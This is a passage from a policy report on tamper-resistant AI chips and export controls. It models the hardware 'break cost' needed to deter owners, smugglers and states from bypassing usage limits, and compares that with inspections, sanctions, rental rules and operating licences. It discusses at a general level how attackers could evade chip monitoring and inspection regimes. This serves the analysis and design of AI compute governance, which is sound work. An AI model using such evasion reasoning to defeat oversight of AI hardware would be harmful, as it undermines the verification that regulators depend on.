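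Even if S is zero on every route, the requirement with p back at 5% is still about $21,500, because renting remains expensive and a smuggler can still lose the chip. Quiet tampering appeals most to cautious attackers, who have far more to lose. If the sanction is worth $500,000 per chip, the requirement at a 5% chance of discovery rises to about $32,900, because the other routes become so risky. But these attackers are also the easiest to deter by inspection, and a 12% chance of discovery would be enough without any hardening.

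Stricter enforcement on the other routes also raises the required break cost. In the earlier example, the cheapest alternative cost $75,700 with both the location checks and the rental rule in force. The break cost would then have to be about $40,000, or 2.7 times the money-only figure. Inspections with a 40% chance of discovery would reduce that requirement to about $11,200, but no longer to zero.

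### The requirement at market prices

The next table applies the formula to the market prices used earlier, in thousands of dollars per chip.

| | Money alone | With risk, p = 5% | Margin at 5% | With risk, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, round numbers | 15 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| H100, October 2026 rent | 15 | 26.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| B300, late 2025 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B300, late November 2026 | 120 | 119 | 1.0 | 61 |

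For the B300 in late 2025, the margin was below 1, so counting detection risk lowered the hardening requirement. This was because a tamperer could still lose the chip, while a buyer who paid for a smuggled server on delivery had little left to lose. By late November 2026, counting risk made almost no difference, but the requirement had risen from about $6,000 to $119,000 because renting had become much more expensive.

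That change also weakens the case for relying on inspections. At the November price, even if inspectors were certain to discover tampering, the requirement would still be about $8,000 per chip with the sanction at $50,000. An attacker who would otherwise pay $189,000 in rent can afford to lose a $69,000 chip. When computing power is this scarce, inspections must be backed by either a much larger sanction or chips that are hard to alter.

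### Reasons to go beyond the formula

The calculation covers the attacker's cost of tampering, but the defender may lose much more. Officials can tell from listings and prices in Shenzhen that smuggled chips are getting through, whereas a bypassed usage limit gives no such warning. A regulator might approve 50,000 chips a year for a country because the limit seems to work, then learn in the third year that owners had been bypassing it from the start and that 150,000 chips were running without it. An attacker may be indifferent between renting and tampering at $23,600, but the regulator would much prefer the rental because it leaves a contract and a payment record. This is a reason to set the break cost above the point of indifference, although nobody has estimated the harm well enough to say how far above.

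Long undetected use adds little to the attacker's side of the calculation. If discovery comes only when the chip is worn out, L is zero, and the requirement rises from $23,600 to about $26,300. The effect on the defender could again be much larger. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider violations that nobody could recover from, or that would leave nobody able to punish the violator. They argue that rules enforced inside the chip would be especially valuable in such cases because they stop a violation before it happens. A high p would help little there unless discovery came early.

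A stronger reason for a margin is that attackers can copy some bypasses. If an attack costs $1 billion to develop and nothing to repeat, the cost per chip falls below the required $23,600 once the attacker has more than about 42,000 chips. Relying on the difficulty of finding the first attack therefore protects only small fleets.

Hardware that makes each chip slow and risky to alter avoids this problem. Petrie's design has 10,000 security blocks, most of which an attacker must disable. If that takes 5,000 separate alterations, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining the chip, about 61% of the chips survive. The attacker then loses about $19,500 in ruined chips for each working one, which is close to the whole requirement before labour and equipment costs. If the chance of ruin is one in 1,000, fewer than 1% survive, and the attacker needs about 150 chips, worth $4.5 million, for each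 one that works. Both failure rates are invented, but they show how strongly b depends on the true rate, which only testing could establish.

Petrie's blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who scans one finds no secret to steal. The private keys that sign the licences are kept elsewhere, and anyone who stole them could issue unlimited valid licences without tampering with a chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and giving each batch of chips its own keys, so that one theft would not unlock every chip.

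Frequent firmware updates would limit the damage from a bypass that the defender knows about. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could refuse to operate unless it had installed new firmware in, say, the past three months. But the defender would not know about a covert tamperer's bypass, and so would not be working on a fix. Firmware also cannot repair every hardware flaw.

Designers also have to allow for errors in their estimates of b. If the true break cost could be half their estimate, they have to aim for about $47,000 to be reasonably sure of $23,600. They would need this allowance even if tampering were easy to detect. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips, which could narrow the uncertainty. But an unclaimed prize is only moderate evidence of strength, because someone who finds a bypass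 may be able to sell it for more than the prize.

### Reasons to spend the money on inspection

Inspecting a sample of chips costs less than hardening all of them. By the sampling formula, if the owner of a 10,000-chip site has altered 1% of its chips, inspectors who open 51 at random have a 40% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If opening ruins all 51, the inspection costs about $1.5 million, or $153 per chip at the site. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that buyers would consider a 1–2% cost increase a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, or 5% where regulations required the feature. At 5%, hardening would cost $1,500 per chip, about ten times as much as the inspection, and nobody has shown that spending 5% would achieve a break cost of $23,600.

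The advantage shrinks, but doesn't disappear, if inspectors often fail to recognise an altered chip. If their test has a 50% chance of working against the owner's technique, they would have to open about 160 chips, at $480 per chip on site, to have a 40% chance of detecting the tampering. If the test has less than a 40% chance of working, no sample is large enough to reach that level.

Timing also matters, because inspectors who arrive when the chips are nearly worn out take almost nothing from the owner. A 40% chance of such a late discovery would leave a requirement of about $10,600. Inspectors also have to choose the chips and the date themselves. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March listed "periodic" audits as one option among several. Periodic audits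 need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence off site. Commerce could still require short notice when it writes the detailed rules.

The owner of a tampered chip is easier to identify than the buyer of a smuggled one, but this helps only if someone inspects the chip. At a 5% chance of discovery, cutting the chance of attribution from 90% to 20% raises the required break cost by only about $1,700. At a 40% chance of discovery, the same cut raises it from zero to about $9,000. A rule that made owners responsible for the condition of their chips would be much more useful with inspections than without them.

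Hardening also does nothing about the other routes, which may remain cheaper. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* (November 2026) estimates that rented cloud capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official interviewed there, welcomed the rental rule but said that closing some loopholes makes others more important. The rule does not, for example, cover renting from data centres inside the United States. If a front company can rent in Virginia at the ordinary price with little scrutiny, A stays low, and extra protection on chips abroad mostly goes unused.

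Hardware is also slow to change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new protection would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace unprotected ones in leading AI work. The B300's required break cost changed by a factor of nearly 20 in about one year. Manufacturers cannot design to a figure that unstable, so a precise margin such as 1.6 should carry little weight in a specification. Inspectors, by contrast, need only months to change how many chips they open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that owners or inspectors could retrofit some monitoring devices, such as network taps and power sensors, to existing chips. These would raise p without altering the chip.

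### Which attackers designers have in mind

CNAS's three settings require different amounts of protection. A small b is enough in a minimally adversarial setting. The margin formula applies to the covertly adversarial setting, where the attacker has money but still fears discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, seals and inspections lose most of their value.

CNAS proposed introducing protection in the same order. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and then chips so hard to alter that inspections would matter less. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to build adequate hardware security. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

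For Petrie and Aarne, the choice depends on what the hardware has to prove. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), adds a "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The developer could then show, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checks on past work, if nobody could alter a large number of chips unnoticed. If a seal is broken, the other side knows to disregard that chip's reports. Guarantees about future work are harder to enforce, because the owner could follow the rules for a year, then cut out the guarantee processor and use the chip freely. Inspectors would see the damage only after the promise had been broken. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure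 to disable the chip permanently before an intruder can reach the guarantee processor or its keys. In this report's terms, self-disabling hardware adds the chip's value to the cost of every failed attempt, whether or not anyone is watching.

They also describe how the attacker's resources vary with the setting. A company evading domestic rules would probably confine the secret to a few trusted employees, and might alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. It might even have helped design or manufacture the hardware and planted a weakness only it knew about. Its break cost would then be far below what independent testers measured.

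Large groups can keep secrets too. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. Volkswagen sold such cars in the United States for about six years before regulators announced the violation in 2015, after an inquiry that began with independent road tests. Leaks by staff may therefore come too late to add much to p, and measurements the owner doesn't control may add more.

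Their general standard is that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They credit unannounced inspections with making covert violations of the Biological Weapons Convention less worthwhile. This is a poor example because the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Petrie's off-switch paper uses a harsher test. It aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by the covert $1 billion project described earlier. At 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, about four times the requirement in the round-number example. A group that cared only about cost would rent long before spending that much. Petrie's attacker makes sense if it cannot rent, for instance because providers screen large customers well, or if it values secrecy far more than money.

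### When the attacker stops hiding

A state that openly breaks an agreement has already accepted discovery, so p is 1 and the risk of detection no longer deters it. L is close to zero if inspectors cannot enter and the chips keep running. S is also close to zero if the state's trading partners have already imposed every penalty they are willing to. The lawful price V drops out of the formula because the state has already paid for its chips, so it compares b with the full cost of the alternative, $58,600 in the round-number example. A state that can neither rent nor smuggle as much as it needs would pay up to whatever the computing power is worth to it.

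A state that cheats openly may still face some penalty through lost future supply, but that loss matters less as its stock of chips grows. A state that buys 100,000 chips a year has much more to lose by cheating openly in the first year than in the fifth, when it may have enough for its purposes. Sellers can reduce the incentive to cheat by delivering chips gradually, or by selling only chips that need regular authorisation.

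An open attacker also has to think about time. Work on individual chips can go only as fast as the equipment allows:

days = (chips × hours per chip) / (24 × workstations)

With 50 workstations running around the clock, altering 10,000 chips takes 33 days at four hours per chip and about 22 months at 80 hours per chip. At $100 an hour, 80 hours of work costs $8,000 per chip, far too little to deter a covert attacker on the earlier figures. The delay might still frustrate a state that wanted to train a model before its rivals could respond. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for leading AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. If that launch came just as the state began altering its chips, 22 months would use up roughly half to two-thirds of the time the chips had left.

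More workstations shorten the delay. Petrie and Aarne also expect that a state could assign thousands of experts to look for weaknesses. If the experts found one in the software that checks the rules, the state might be able to exploit it across its whole fleet, and the time per chip would hardly matter.

Whether the delay is useful depends on what the chip does in the meantime. A chip with only a location check keeps computing while its owner tampers with it. Petrie's blocks stop when their allowance runs out, and he suggests licences that last for days, long enough to cover a break in communications. If a state repudiated an agreement that used such licences, its chips would stop within days and stay idle until it had altered them.

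### Operating licences and Representative Foster's plan

Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill would bring American law closer to that design. In an earlier interview with Reuters, he described a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The tracking rules would resemble the Chip Security Act, but the licensing rules would go much further. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Act as drafted postpones even measures such as slowing a chip down until officials have studied them.

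An operating licence changes the formula because smugglers would also have to break the chip. At October 2026 rents, smuggling an H100 cost $61,500 with risk included, and renting one cost $78,700. With a licence check on every chip, smuggling one would cost $61,500 plus b, the cost of breaking it, assuming that any seizure came before the chip was broken. Renting would be cheaper than smuggling once b exceeded about $17,200. Hardening would then protect against smuggling as well as tampering, which justifies spending more on it.

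The margin would also have to be higher if smuggling were no longer cheap, because an attacker considering tampering would then compare it with renting at $78,700. The break cost needed to deter that attacker would rise from about $26,400 to $42,800. An owner whose licence had lapsed would be harder still to deter, because the locked chip has no resale value and the owner would only have to pay the break cost, b, and risk discovery. In the round-number example, deterring that owner takes a break cost of about $53,600, more than twice the $26,400 needed for someone who still has to buy the chip.

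These higher figures would take years to apply in full. Chips sold before the law took effect would contain no licence check, and smugglers could keep trading them until they wore out or became too slow. As long as enough of these older chips remain for sale, the alternative to tampering stays cheaper and new chips need less protection.

It is also unclear whether chipmakers could deliver licences soon. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances, which concerned the tracking measures in the present Act. A firmware licence might follow fairly quickly, but firmware bypasses are the cheapest for attackers to copy. Petrie's scattered blocks would need a new generation of chips. His paper also leaves open who should authorise a chip's use, suggesting domestic regulators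 or the members of an international agreement. Whoever holds that power could stop a lawful owner's chips by withholding a signature, so the choice will matter to foreign buyers as well as smugglers.
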